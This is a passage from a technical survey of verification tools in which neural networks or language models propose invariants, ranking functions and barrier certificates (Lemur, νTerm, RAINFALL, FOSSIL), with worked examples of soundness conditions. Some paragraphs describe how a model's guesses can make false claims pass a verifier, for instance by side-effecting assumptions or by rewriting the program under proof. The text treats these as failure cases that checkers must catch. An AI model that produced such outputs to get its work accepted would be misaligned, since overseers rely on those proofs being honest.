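Quokka makes one guess, and the result is inconclusive if the verifier cannot prove that guess in time. But a useful guess may be hard to prove, and may need another guess to support it. In *LEMUR*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2024) give rules for building chains of guesses, and describe their system as the first formalization of a hybrid of language models and automated reasoners.

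Lemur's state consists of the program, at most one assumption, and a stack of goals. The specification is at the bottom of the stack, and Lemur tries to prove the goal on top. At the start, the stack contains only the specification and there is no assumption. A language model supplies the guesses, and a verifier answers each query with one of the same three answers as in Quokka.

In the table below, p is a goal and q is a guess.

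| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | the verifier can neither prove nor refute the top goal p | assumes a guess q from the model |
| Decide | the verifier proves the top goal p with q assumed | puts q on the stack as the new top goal and drops the assumption |
| Repair 1 | the top goal p remains inconclusive with q assumed | replaces q by a revised guess from the model |
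| Repair 2 | q is the top goal, above p, and the verifier refutes it without assumptions | removes q and assumes a revised guess for p |
| Backtrack | q is the top goal, above p, and the verifier does not prove it | removes q and assumes a new guess for p |
| Success 1 | the verifier proves the top goal without assumptions | ends with success |
| Success 2 | q is the top goal, above p, q has one fixed truth value in each run, and p follows when q is assumed false | ends with success |
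| Fail | the specification is the only goal, and the verifier refutes it, with or without an assumption | ends with failure |

Once a guess has turned out to be useful as an assumption, Lemur's Decide rule makes it a goal that the verifier must prove on the original program.

Wu and colleagues work through a counter program that resembles the running loop. An unsigned 32-bit integer x starts at 0, each round adds 4, and the program asserts after each addition that x is not 30. The assertion is true because x is always a multiple of 4, even after it passes its largest value and returns to 0. (The paper's explanation, that x is never divisible by 3, is a slip, since x is 12 after three rounds.) They adapted the program from one in SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, where 19 of the 24 tools failed on the original.

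Suppose the verifier cannot decide the assertion alone, and the model proposes two guesses for the start of the loop body, "x mod 2 = 0" and "x mod 4 = 1".

Lemur might first assume "x mod 2 = 0". This is true but too weak, because 26 is even and the next round would take it to 30. The verifier's answer is inconclusive, so Lemur applies Repair 1 and the model strengthens the guess to "x mod 4 = 0". The verifier can now prove the assertion, because if x is a multiple of 4, so is x + 4, and 30 is not a multiple of 4. Decide moves "x mod 4 = 0" to the top of the stack and removes the assumption. The verifier proves this goal on the original program, since 0 is a multiple of 4 and adding 4 preserves that. Success 1 then ends the search.

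If Lemur starts with "x mod 4 = 1" instead, the guess is false on the first visit, when x is 0. Assuming it stops every run before x has changed, so the verifier can prove "x ≠ 30" for the modified program. Decide then puts the guess on the stack, where it has to hold without any assumption. The verifier cannot prove it, so Backtrack removes it and Lemur tries something else. Fail does not apply, because the refuted goal is only a guess, and a false guess does not show that the specification is false.

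### The proof for a chain of guesses

The soundness theorems state that if Lemur reaches success from the initial state, the specification is true in every run, and that if it reaches failure, some run violates the specification. In the extended version of the paper, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023) derive the first theorem from the fact that every goal on the stack implies the specification, meaning that the specification is true in every run of the program with that goal assumed.

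Every goal on the stack implies the specification. This holds at the start because the specification implies itself. Only Decide adds a goal, and it adds q above p only when the verifier has proved that q implies p. In any run of the program with q assumed, p is therefore true throughout, so assuming p would not have stopped the run either. Since p already implies the specification, the specification is true in that run, and so q implies it too. The other rules leave the stack as it is or shorten it.

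When Success 1 applies, the verifier has proved the top goal on the original program, and that goal implies the specification. The rest of the proof is the same as for Quokka's "proved" result. The theorem about failure has the same proof as Quokka's "refuted" result, because an assumption cannot create a violation.

These theorems do not guarantee that the search ends. The model might go on proposing useless guesses for one goal. The stack could also grow without limit if the model kept proposing false guesses that the verifier could not refute, each of which implied the goal below it. Decide would keep adding these guesses, but the proof could not succeed however many it added, because the verifier would still have to prove the last one without assumptions.

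Wu and colleagues prevent both with limits. Their algorithm tries at most a fixed number of guesses for each goal, and every guess must belong to an earlier line of the program than the goal it supports. Since a program has finitely many lines, the search always ends, though possibly without an answer. The limits also make the algorithm miss some proofs. For instance, once "x mod 4 = 0" at the start of the loop body is a goal, no guess at that place can support it.

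How often Lemur succeeds depends on the model. Wu and colleagues selected 47 short programs from SV-COMP that neither Ultimate Automizer nor ESBMC, another verifier for C, could solve in ten minutes. With fifteen minutes per program, Lemur solved 25 of them using GPT-4 and 14 using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the two Repair rules, the GPT-4 version solved 19. Each verifier alone solved one program in fifteen minutes. In twelve hours, Ultimate Automizer solved two and ESBMC solved four. On a program from another collection, Lemur needed 90 proposals before it found a proof.

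The comparison favours Lemur because the selection left out everything the two verifiers could solve quickly. But the selection does not fully explain the gain. Wei and colleagues later drew 50 programs at random from those Ultimate Automizer had failed to solve in 600 seconds, and Lemur solved 12 of them.

### A false guess that completes a proof

Success 2 uses a false guess. Suppose Decide has put q on the stack above p, so the verifier has proved p assuming q. If the verifier can also prove p assuming "not q", the two proofs may together cover every run, whether or not q is an invariant.

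For example, in a variation on the running loop, an outside input sets a switch before the loop starts, and the switch never changes afterwards. As before, x starts at 3. Each round adds 7 to x if the switch is on and subtracts 1 if it is off. The specification is again that x never equals 700.

A model guesses "the switch is on". This is false as an invariant, because the switch is off in some runs, but it still helps by splitting an awkward proof into two easy cases. If the switch is on, the remainder argument proves the specification. If it is off, x never rises above 3, which also proves the specification. The switch never changes during a run, so the two cases cover every run and the specification holds in all of them.

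The rule requires the guess to have one fixed truth value in each run, a property that Wu and colleagues call stability. The value may differ between runs, as it does for the switch, but it may not change during a run. To see what goes wrong otherwise, return to the original loop and the false claim "x ≠ 703", and split on the guess "x ≤ 696":

- With "x ≤ 696" assumed, the run stops at 703, before the program tests the claim.
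- With "x > 696" assumed, the run stops at once, because x is 3.

The verifier correctly proves "x ≠ 703" in both modified programs, but the original program violates it. When the original program runs, the guess holds on the first hundred visits to the top of the loop and fails on the next, so neither proof covers the whole run up to the point where x reaches 703.

Lemur therefore has to establish stability before it uses the rule. Wu and colleagues observe that every property of a program without loops is stable. A guess is also stable if the variables in it, such as the switch, never change after the run first reaches the guess. The stability test is part of the trusted base, because if it wrongly passed "x ≤ 696", Lemur could accept the false claim about 703.

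### Guesses that change the program

All of these proofs require that an assumption changes no variable. A logical formula cannot change a variable, but a model that writes its guess in C can produce an expression that does. For example, the assignment "x = 3" could pass both of Quokka's queries.

Suppose the target is the false claim "x ≠ 703" and the guess is "x = 3" at the top of the loop. C reads the guess as an assignment, which has the value 3, and treats any nonzero value as true. In query 1, the assertion sets x to 3 and counts as true, so the verifier finds no violation. In query 2, the assumption sets x back to 3 on every visit, just before the program tests the target, so x never gets past 10 and the verifier proves that it is never 703. Because both queries are proved, DEC-PROP applies and the false claim passes.

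The soundness theorem still holds, because it covers only guesses that describe the state without changing it, and "x = 3" changes it. The verifier's answers to both queries are correct, but they are about a different program.

Quokka prompts the model not to modify any variable, but the model may still produce guesses that do. Wei and colleagues therefore filter out guesses that contain "++", "--", a combined assignment such as "+=", or a single equals sign. Comparisons such as "==" and "<=" are allowed. The C parser or the verifier has to catch any other unsuitable guess.

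A list of forbidden symbols can miss unsafe guesses. A guess could contain none of these operators but call a function that changes x. If a tool pastes text directly between the brackets of an assume statement, a guess could also close the bracket early and add a command that ends the program. Every run would then finish before reaching the target, so the verifier could prove any target. A safer tool would first parse the guess as a single expression, then accept only variables, constants, and operators and functions known to have no side effects.

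A tool must also prove a guess at the same place in the program where it assumes it. "x == 3" is true before the example loop begins but false at the top of the loop after one iteration. If a tool proved it before the loop and assumed it at the top of the loop, the assumption would stop every run at x = 10, and the claim about 703 would pass again. Quokka and Lemur avoid this by treating the formula and its place as one unit. Wu and colleagues found that GPT models often got line numbers slightly wrong, so they put named markers in the program and had the model refer to those. A misplaced guess would leave Lemur without a proof, but it would not make a false claim pass, because the verifier has to prove the guess where it was assumed.

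As a general rule, the proposer may supply a formula and its location in the program, but may not change the program, the specification or the assumptions the final proof depends on. In keeping with this rule, no step of Lemur's calculus changes the program, and some later systems also keep the specification fixed while a model works on the proof.

Wu and colleagues contrast this with ESBMC-AI, in which a language model repairs faulty C code. That system assumes the rewritten program is valid, which is difficult to check automatically because it requires proving that two programs are equivalent. Wu and colleagues suggest that Lemur might one day let a model rewrite the program too, if the rewriting preserves the invariants. The verifier would then check a program written by the model, and the result would apply to the original only if something other than the model established the connection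 between the two programs.

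## νTerm: neural ranking functions and termination

To prove that a loop ends, a verifier needs a ranking function, which is a measure of the program's state that has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed amount with each iteration. Termination is undecidable in general, so tools guess ranking functions too. νTerm, the termination prover for Java described in *Neural Termination Analysis* (Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, 2022), uses a small neural network as the ranking function, whereas the language models in Loopy, Quokka and Lemur write formulas.

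### Two conditions that imply termination

Write the loop as "while B do S" again. A function f from states to real numbers is a ranking function if, for some fixed number δ > 0, it meets two conditions:

- Bound: f(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- Fall: from every state s that satisfies B, running S once leads to a state s′ with f(s′) ≤ f(s) − δ.

Suppose the loop starts in state s₀ and completes k rounds. Then f is at most f(s₀) − kδ by the fall condition and at least 0 by the bound condition, so k is at most f(s₀)/δ. The loop therefore terminates, provided each round does.

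Suppose the test "x < 700" replaces the outside signal in the running loop. The function max(707 − x, 0) is never negative, and it falls by exactly 7 in every round that starts with x below 700. It starts at 704, so the loop runs for at most 704/7 rounds, which rounds down to 100, and it does run exactly 100. In the original version, the signal can keep the loop going forever, so no function meets both conditions and no proposer can get a proof of termination accepted.

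The fixed amount δ is easy to overlook. Suppose y is a real number that starts at 1, and a loop halves y while y is positive. It takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which are all positive, so the loop never ends. But max(y, 0) is never negative and falls in every round. A verifier that only required a fall would search for a positive y with y/2 ≥ y, find none, and declare that the loop terminates. The solver's answer would be correct, and the verifier's conclusion would be false. (On a real computer, rounding eventually turns y into 0. The example is about the real numbers of mathematics.)

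With δ in the condition, the solver looks for a positive y that falls by less than δ. The value y = δ falls by only δ/2, so the check rejects the function. Choosing a smaller δ doesn't help, because the same δ has to work for every state.

Whole numbers don't have this problem, since a whole number that decreases must decrease by at least 1. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, require only that the measure decrease, and they restrict it to kinds of number for which any decrease is enough. They note that this condition is not enough for rational or real numbers. A network's output need not be a whole number, so νTerm fixes δ in advance.

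As with invariants, soundness depends on the conditions and on the solver that checks them, not on the proposer. If a condition is too weak, even a sensible candidate can lead to a false result.

### From program runs to a query

νTerm first runs the program on randomly chosen inputs. It pauses the program at every visit to the top of a loop and records the values of the local variables. Two consecutive records form a pair that shows the state before and after one round. For the main experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues used 1,000 runs per program, with at most 1,000 records each.

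The network, which usually has seven neurons, then trains on these pairs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the variables, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with 0. The network then adds the neurons' outputs using fixed, non-negative weights. Its output therefore can't be negative, so the bound condition holds regardless of how training goes.

Training is meant to achieve the fall condition. The penalty for each pair is max(f(s′) − f(s) + δ, 0), which is zero exactly when the output falls by at least δ. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty.

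After training, the weights become constants in a formula. νTerm also translates one round of the loop into a formula. The solver Z3 then searches for states s and s′ where one round leads from s to s′ but f(s) < f(s′) + δ. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the fall condition holds for every state and νTerm reports that the loop terminates. If Z3 finds such a pair, νTerm gives no verdict on the program. In the experiments, the formula treated Java's integers as unbounded, an encoding choice unrelated to the network.

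Rounding errors during training cannot invalidate the proof. The network appears in the proof only as a function in the formula that Z3 checks, and nobody has to run it again. If a weight changed slightly when it was written into the formula, Z3 would check the changed function, and any function that passes is enough for the proof.

For nested loops, the network has one output per loop. In one of the paper's examples, an outer loop raises i until it reaches k, and an inner loop raises j until it reaches i. The outputs max(k − i, 0) and max(i − j, 0) work as ranking functions. The second shows that the inner loop always ends, so each iteration of the outer loop ends, and the first limits the number of outer iterations. The proof for the outer loop also relies on the inner loop leaving i and k unchanged.

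### One loop and three networks

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a loop that adds 1 to x while x < y or x < z. The variables are integers and can start at any value. No linear expression works as a ranking function for this loop. For example, −x decreases in every iteration but has no lower bound. The expression y + z − x has no lower bound either, because the loop can run with z above x and y arbitrarily far below zero.

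Suppose training uses a single run that starts at x = −2, y = 3, z = −5. The loop stops when x reaches 3. On this run, max(y − x, 0) takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so with δ = 1 its penalty is zero. The table compares this network with two others.

| Network | On the training run | On all states, with δ = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(y − x, 0) | falls by 1 | fails at x = 5, y = −3, z = 10 | rejected |
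| max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) | falls by 1 | holds | accepted |
| half of the sum above | falls by 1/2 | fails at every state where the loop continues with only one of y and z above x | rejected |

The first network fails when z keeps the loop going. At x = 5, y = −3, z = 10, the loop runs again because 5 < 10, but the network outputs 0 before and after that iteration.

The sum passes because it falls by 1 or 2 in every round, from every state, regardless of the training run. Whenever the loop continues, at least one of y and z is above x. The term for that variable falls by exactly 1 when x rises by 1, and the other term either falls by 1 or stays at 0.

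The third network is a valid ranking function with δ = 1/2. The check uses δ = 1, so it rejects the network even though the loop terminates.

The solver again considers states that the program cannot reach, so some good networks fail. In another of the paper's examples, j starts equal to i, and while i < 100 each round adds 1 to i and then copies i to j. At the top of the loop i and j are always equal, so 100 − i and 100 − j fit the recorded runs equally well. Only 100 − i passes on its own. For max(100 − j, 0), the solver can choose the unreachable state i = 0 and j = 100. The round then changes j to 1, and the output rises from 0 to 99.

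The proof would succeed with the invariant i = j. νTerm takes candidate invariants from the program's text, particularly its conditional statements. It uses a candidate only after Z3 has proved it, because a false assumption could make the check miss states where the network fails.

Giacobbe and colleagues report that νTerm verified the ranking function max(y − x, 0) for a loop that adds 1 to x while x³ < y. If x and y can be any integers, this function does not always decrease. At x = −2 and y = −7, the loop continues because −8 < −7, but the function is 0 before and after the iteration. The proof therefore also needs an extra fact, such as x ≥ 0, which the printed fragment does not state.

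### Few training runs, and what they cost

In νTerm, the training runs only influence which function the solver receives. A function learned from a handful of examples may behave differently on other states, but the solver's query covers every state, so the termination proof does not depend on the runs. A successful check would prove just as much if someone had written the weights by hand.

Poor training data makes νTerm fail more often. Take a loop that replaces x with −2x + 10 while x is positive. If x starts at 5 or more, the loop ends after one iteration. A network trained only on such runs might learn max(x, 0), which falls by at least 5 each time. But the loop also takes x from 3 to 4 and from 1 to 8, and there the function increases. The solver finds these states and rejects the network.

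Giacobbe and colleagues found other weaknesses. A loop that counts to ten million produces runs too long to record in full, and such a large constant is hard for the network to learn. One benchmark needed a measure that depends on whether a number is even, which their networks could not express. In each case νTerm fails to prove that a terminating program terminates.

νTerm's developers tested it on 110 programs from two existing collections, leaving out programs that do not terminate, that call functions, or that have more than two nested loops. They also wrote 14 programs with loop tests that were non-linear or joined by "or", to show where a network might do better than other methods. Each tool had 60 seconds per program. Because training is random, νTerm's figures are averages over five runs. The paper gives AProVE's total as 102, but the three results listed for AProVE add up to 101.

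| Tool | AProVE collection (38) | SV-COMP collection (72) | Written for νTerm (14) | All (124) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| νTerm | 34.6 | 49.6 | 13 | 97.2 |
| AProVE | 34 | 64 | 3 | 101 |
| Ultimate | 34 | 61 | 1 | 96 |
| DynamiTe | 31 | 46 | 7 | 84 |

νTerm proved termination for 84.2 of the 110 existing programs, well behind AProVE's 98 and Ultimate's 95. It overtook Ultimate overall only because of the 14 programs written for it, so the total is weak evidence of which tool was better in general. Those 14 show that a network can find measures the other tools missed. For example, neither AProVE nor Ultimate found a proof for a loop that adds 1 to *a* while 4a² ≤ n. The loop test is non-linear, but νTerm needed only one neuron for a simple measure, max(n − a + 1, 0).

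The comparison is now of historical interest, though AProVE and Ultimate Automizer are still leading tools. Li and colleagues place both in the top three of the 2026 SV-COMP termination category. In the experiments, training still went well with up to ten conditions joined by "or", but checking the network became the bottleneck, a limit that later work also found.

### Hardware that never stops

Most hardware should keep running, so termination is the wrong goal for it. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) adapts ranking functions to prove properties of endless runs, such as that every request eventually gets an answer. Engineers write these properties in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

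Their example is a controller that repeatedly fills a buffer with seven packets and then empties it. The specification requires the buffer to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. A run violates it if, after some point, the buffer is never full or is never empty.

The method adds an automaton, a small state machine that checks the run for a violation. It begins in a waiting state. At any moment it may guess that the buffer will never be full again and move to a marked state, where it can continue only while the buffer is not full. A second marked state works the same way for the guess that the buffer will never be empty again. The specification fails exactly when some run lets the automaton visit marked states infinitely often.

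The condition on the ranking function is therefore slightly different. The function must never rise, and it must fall by at least 1 whenever the automaton steps from a marked state. The hardware has finitely many states, so the function has a lowest value and can fall only finitely many times. The automaton therefore visits marked states only finitely many times, so no run violates the specification.

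In the buffer example, the function for "never full again" counts down to the next time the buffer is full. It is 14 just after the buffer stops being full and 1 when the buffer is full again. The next step would reset it to 14, but the automaton cannot take that step, because the buffer has become full again, contrary to the automaton's assumption. In the waiting state the function is always 14, so moving to a marked state never increases it.

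The tool multiplies the network's real-valued weights by a power of two and rounds them to integers. Rounding can ruin a good network, but it cannot lead to a false proof because the solver checks the rounded version. If the solver finds a counterexample, the tool adds it to the training data and retrains the network, which was necessary for only four tasks.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks with five hours for each:

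| Tool | Tasks proved |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

The tasks came from only ten designs, each in many sizes, so the totals depend heavily on how well a tool performs on each design. On the VGA design, the neural method failed all ten tasks because training got stuck, while the commercial tool proved all ten. On a design for serial communication, the neural method took minutes per task, while the other three tools took less than a second. Checking took longer than training in 97% of tasks.

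The 2024 method checks the fall condition on every state of the hardware, including unreachable ones, so it cannot verify some correct systems. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and the specification says that a signal stays on until the counter reaches 60. The specification would fail if the counter started at 61 with the signal already off, so no ranking function can satisfy the condition on all states.

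*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) solved this by using one network as both the ranking function and the invariant. The learner also chooses a limit κ. Every starting state must have a rank of at most κ, and no step from a state within that limit may increase the rank. The states with rank at most κ therefore form an inductive invariant, and the fall condition has to hold only inside it. The method was faster than the leading model checkers on 61% of the tasks that needed both an invariant and a ranking function, but it had no advantage on tasks that needed only an invariant.

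### Language models that guess bounds and measures

A language model can also propose a termination argument directly. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026) describes LIFT, in which the model suggests an upper limit on the number of loop iterations. A formal procedure then validates or refutes the suggestion, and if it fails, LIFT passes the reason back to the model.

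A loop bound proves termination in the same way as a ranking function. A counter added to the loop starts at 0 and rises by 1 in each iteration. If the counter never exceeds a number B fixed by the starting state, then B minus the counter is never negative and falls by 1 in each iteration. The bound need not be exact, so for a loop that subtracts 1 from a positive x until x reaches 0, twice the starting value of x works as well as the exact number of iterations.

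LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 public benchmark programs. Li and colleagues later reran LIFT on the 170 programs that terminate, using a different model and at most six requests per program, and it proved 140. Their own tool, RAINFALL, proved 161 with the same model and limit.

Li and colleagues built RAINFALL, which uses a language model to guess ranking functions. The model fills four gaps in the C program with code that computes the ranking function before and after each loop iteration, and with assertions that the function meets the conditions. Ultimate Automizer then tries to prove the assertions. Writing code gives the model more freedom than writing a formula would, so RAINFALL has to check the code itself as well as whether the assertions hold.

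One of the paper's examples is a loop that subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, while x is positive. If y starts below zero, x grows at first. A measure with two phases handles this, because −y falls until y is positive and x falls from then on. In one faulty answer, the model changed "x = x − y" to "x = x − 1" and offered x as the measure, which would have proved that a different program terminates. RAINFALL catches this by removing the model's additions and comparing what is left with the original program.

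Another answer kept the program intact but left out the assertion that x falls in the second phase. The remaining assertions were true, but they would also be true of a loop that adds y to x once y is positive, and that loop can run forever. They were too weak, like the condition in the halving example. RAINFALL therefore accepts only assertions that match one of three fixed patterns, each of which is enough to prove termination.

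Across the 170 programs, RAINFALL's checks caught 3 changed programs, 16 incomplete answers and 5 sets of assertions that failed the final check. Most of these errors would have got past a verifier that tested only the assertions the model wrote. In a variant, the model supplied only the measure and the tool wrote the assertions itself, which rules out changed programs and incomplete answers. On the full set of 358 programs, the variant proved 326, only 7 fewer than RAINFALL.

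Of the same 358 programs, Loopy proved that 314 terminate. PROTON, which won the 2026 SV-COMP termination category, proved 311, Ultimate Automizer 283 and AProVE 282. Some programs appear twice in the set, and the model may have seen others in training. That could inflate the score, but it would not make any of the proofs invalid.

RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs, partly because of bad guesses. For five of the nine, the verifier could not check the proposed measures within 60 seconds, but it proved three of those five when given ten minutes.

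## FOSSIL: neural barrier functions for continuous systems

Unlike loops and digital hardware, which change in steps, a pendulum or an aircraft changes continuously. Engineers describe such a system with a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of every variable in every state. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a starting point. A safety specification defines a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states, and requires that no trajectory from an initial state reaches an unsafe one. To prove this, a verifier can use a barrier function, which plays the role of an inductive invariant. FOSSIL trains neural networks to serve as barrier functions.

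### Three conditions on a barrier function

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give these conditions:

- Initial: B is at most 0 in every initial state.
- Unsafe: B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- Border: wherever B equals 0, it is falling along the motion, so dB/dt < 0.

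Checking the border condition doesn't require solving the differential equation. By the chain rule, dB/dt is the slope of B in each variable times that variable's rate of change, summed over the variables, so it depends only on the current state.

Suppose a trajectory starts in an initial state and later reaches an unsafe one. B changes continuously from at most 0 at the start to above 0 at the end, so there is a last moment when it equals 0. B is positive immediately afterwards, so it cannot be falling at that moment. This contradicts the border condition, so no such trajectory exists.

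The states where B is at most 0 therefore form an invariant. For a loop, the step condition has to cover every state in the invariant, because one iteration can jump from deep inside it to outside. A continuous trajectory has to cross the border to leave, so checking the border is enough.

B would also prove the system safe if it were at most 0 on every reachable state and above 0 on every unsafe one. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) starts from this condition but notes that it cannot be checked effectively in general, so practical methods use stronger ones.

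At the border, B must be strictly decreasing. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020), which FOSSIL builds on, requires only that B not increase there, and this is too weak. Suppose dx/dt = 1, x starts at −1, and x is unsafe from 1 upwards. For B = x³, the rate dB/dt is 3x², which is 0 at the border x = 0. B meets all three conditions in their weaker form, yet x reaches 1 after two units of time. The paper's training procedure aims for a negative rate, which makes such functions less likely, but a sound check cannot rely on the training.

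### One equation and four guesses

Suppose x follows the equation dx/dt = −x, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2. The system is safe because the equation pulls x towards 0. The table shows how four candidates fare.

| Candidate B | At most 0 initially? | Above 0 when unsafe? | Falling where B = 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 2 | yes | yes | yes: rate −4 at x = ±√2 | accepted |
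| x − 1.5 | yes | no: −3.5 at x = −2 | yes: rate −1.5 at x = 1.5 | rejected |
| x² − 0.5 | no: 0.5 at x = 1 | yes | yes: rate −1 at both borders | rejected |
| (x² − 1.5)(x² − 2)(x² − 2.5) | yes | yes | no: rate +1 at x = √2 | rejected |

For x² − 2, the slope is 2x and x changes at rate −x, so dB/dt = −2x². This is −4 at the border, where x² = 2. The candidate x − 1.5 excludes unsafe states only on the positive side. The long candidate separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, but it has an extra wiggle between them, as an imperfectly trained network might.

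If the equation were dx/dt = x, the system would be unsafe, because x would grow from 1 to 2 in about 0.7 units of time. The candidate x² − 2 would fail because its rate of change at the border would be +4, and every other candidate would fail some condition too.

A network with one hidden neuron that squares its input can compute x² − 2 exactly. Training is more likely to produce something like 0.97x² − 1.9, which also passes. Any function ax² − c passes if a is positive and c is at least a but less than 4a, so the weights need not be accurate. As with νTerm, the proof would be the same if a person had written the formula.

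### Training, checking and retraining

Abate and colleagues released the tool with a paper of the same name, *FOSSIL* (2021). Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, extended it from two kinds of certificate to seven, including proofs that a system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states. For a barrier function, FOSSIL works as follows:

1. Draw sample points from the initial set, the unsafe set and the whole region under study.
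2. Train the network to have the right sign on the initial and unsafe samples and to fall along the motion on samples where B is close to 0.
3. Convert the network into a formula and round its coefficients.
4. Have a solver search the whole region for a point that violates any of the three conditions.
5. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, report that the system is safe.

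Training uses a band around B = 0 because a random sample almost never lands exactly on the border, but the solver's query uses the exact border. As with νTerm's ranking functions, rounding happens before the check, so it can make a candidate invalid but can't make a proof unsound.

One counterexample gives the network little to learn from, so FOSSIL adds random points around it and follows the gradient of B or of dB/dt to find points where the violation is worse.

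Suppose the network can compute only straight lines, ax + b, and learns x − 1.5. The solver returns x = −2 as a counterexample, but retraining cannot fix the candidate. A line's value at 0 is the average of its values at −2 and 2, so a line that is positive at both unsafe points is also positive at 0, which is an initial state. The loop would continue until it reached its limit, which Edwards and colleagues set at 25 rounds for a barrier function. They then count the run as a failure.

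Fossil 2.0 can also train a controller, the component that reads the state and steers the system, which means the proposer supplies part of the system being verified. FOSSIL inserts the controller into the differential equation before the check, so the proof holds only for the system with that controller. The proof is about the equation, and it applies to the physical system only if the equation encodes that system correctly.

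### Early results

Peruffo and colleagues tested the method on a laptop, using eight systems with two to eight variables. It found a barrier function for each in 14 to 170 seconds and at most eight rounds. For one problem, in which an aircraft must avoid an obstacle, an earlier method had trained once on about 2.1 million evenly spaced samples, which took 53 minutes when they reran it. The new method started from 500 samples and trained for 20 seconds.

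Checking takes much longer as systems grow. For three similar systems with four, six and eight variables, the solver took 0.2, 1.3 and 75 seconds. But the two larger systems are weak evidence about safety proofs, because the paper defines their unsafe sets as lying entirely outside the region under study, so no trajectory that stays within the region could reach them.

Edwards and colleagues compared the two releases of FOSSIL on two barrier problems with two variables each, running each problem ten times. Fossil 2.0 raised the success rate from 10% to 100% on one problem and from 50% to 100% on the other, and it cut the average time for successful runs from 100 to 7 seconds and from 102 to 29 seconds, respectively. On a system with eight variables, it succeeded in 70% of runs and took 124 seconds on average.

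### Violations that do not exist

When the equation and the candidate contain only polynomials, FOSSIL can use Z3, whose answers are exact both when a formula has a solution and when it has none. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines and exponentials, so for these FOSSIL uses dReal, which works to a small positive tolerance δ chosen by the user. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶.

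*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines what such a solver guarantees. The solver reports either that the formula has no solution or that a slightly loosened version, in which each comparison may be off by up to δ, has one. The "no solution" answer applies to the exact formula. In FOSSIL the formula describes a violation, so this answer means that no violation exists. The other answer may mean a real violation or only a near miss.

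The function B = x² − 1 is a valid barrier function for the equation dx/dt = −x. At x = 1 it equals 0, which the initial condition permits. But x = 1 also satisfies the loosened query, which accepts any initial state where B is above −δ. dReal may therefore report a violation that doesn't exist, and FOSSIL would reject a good candidate. The candidate x² − 1.0001 equals −0.0001 at x = 1, which is low enough to pass with δ = 10⁻⁶.

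After a false alarm, FOSSIL adds the point to its samples and retrains, which takes time but may produce a candidate with a wider margin. Edwards and colleagues note that the loop might never end, even with a valid candidate, but that the certificates it does verify remain correct. Such false alarms would be a more serious problem in Quokka, because it declares a program faulty when its verifier reports a violation, whereas FOSSIL never declares a system unsafe.

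The tolerance is a bigger problem for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a resting point. A Lyapunov function is 0 at the resting point and must be positive and falling everywhere else, so its values near that point are within δ of a violation. When FOSSIL uses dReal to check a Lyapunov function, it excludes a small region around the resting point, and the proof doesn't cover that region.

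Missing a real violation would be unsound. Suppose dx/dt = 10⁻⁷, x starts at 0, and x is unsafe from 2 upwards. For B = x − 1, the rate of change of B at the border x = 1 is 10⁻⁷, when it should be negative. A check that ignored violations smaller than 10⁻⁶ would accept B, although x reaches 2 after 20 million units of time. dReal has to report this violation because it is real. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that dReal can output proofs of its answers for a separate program to check, which reduces the need to trust the solver.

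### Why a grid of tests is not a proof

Testing the conditions at many points can miss a violation that a solver finds. Suppose x starts at 0, dx/dt = 1, and every x ≥ 2 is unsafe. The system is unsafe because x eventually reaches 2. Now test the candidate B = 100(x − 1.05) at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The initial and unsafe conditions hold at every grid point. The test checks the border condition only at grid points where B is between −1 and 1, but there are none, since B is −5 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 1.1. The candidate therefore passes, even though the system is unsafe. A solver finds the violation at x = 1.05.

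This can happen unintentionally during training. Peruffo and colleagues found that training could reduce the penalty by producing a candidate with no samples in the band around B = 0. They changed the penalty to reward samples in the band, which made the search more efficient.

Checking B on a grid can prove a bound for every state if we also limit how much B can change between grid points. For B = x² − 2 on the initial states, the slope is never steeper than 2. If grid points are 0.1 apart, every initial state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so B differs by at most 0.1 from its value at that point. The largest value on the grid is −1, so B is at most −0.9 on all the initial states. But with 21 grid points per variable, a system with eight variables needs about 38 billion points.

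Floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, needs an error bound for the same reason. Peruffo and colleagues also tried SOSTOOLS, a numerical program that looks for polynomial barrier functions by writing expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. It produced candidates for five of the eight systems. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another, and ran out of time on the other three. *Pegasus* (2020), which describes a tool that generates invariants for continuous systems, reports that barrier functions from such numerical solvers are often inaccurate.

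The same caution applies when a language model is the proposer. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), a language model proposes the barrier function, which then undergoes a sum-of-squares check using the numerical solver MOSEK.

### Training on sets instead of points

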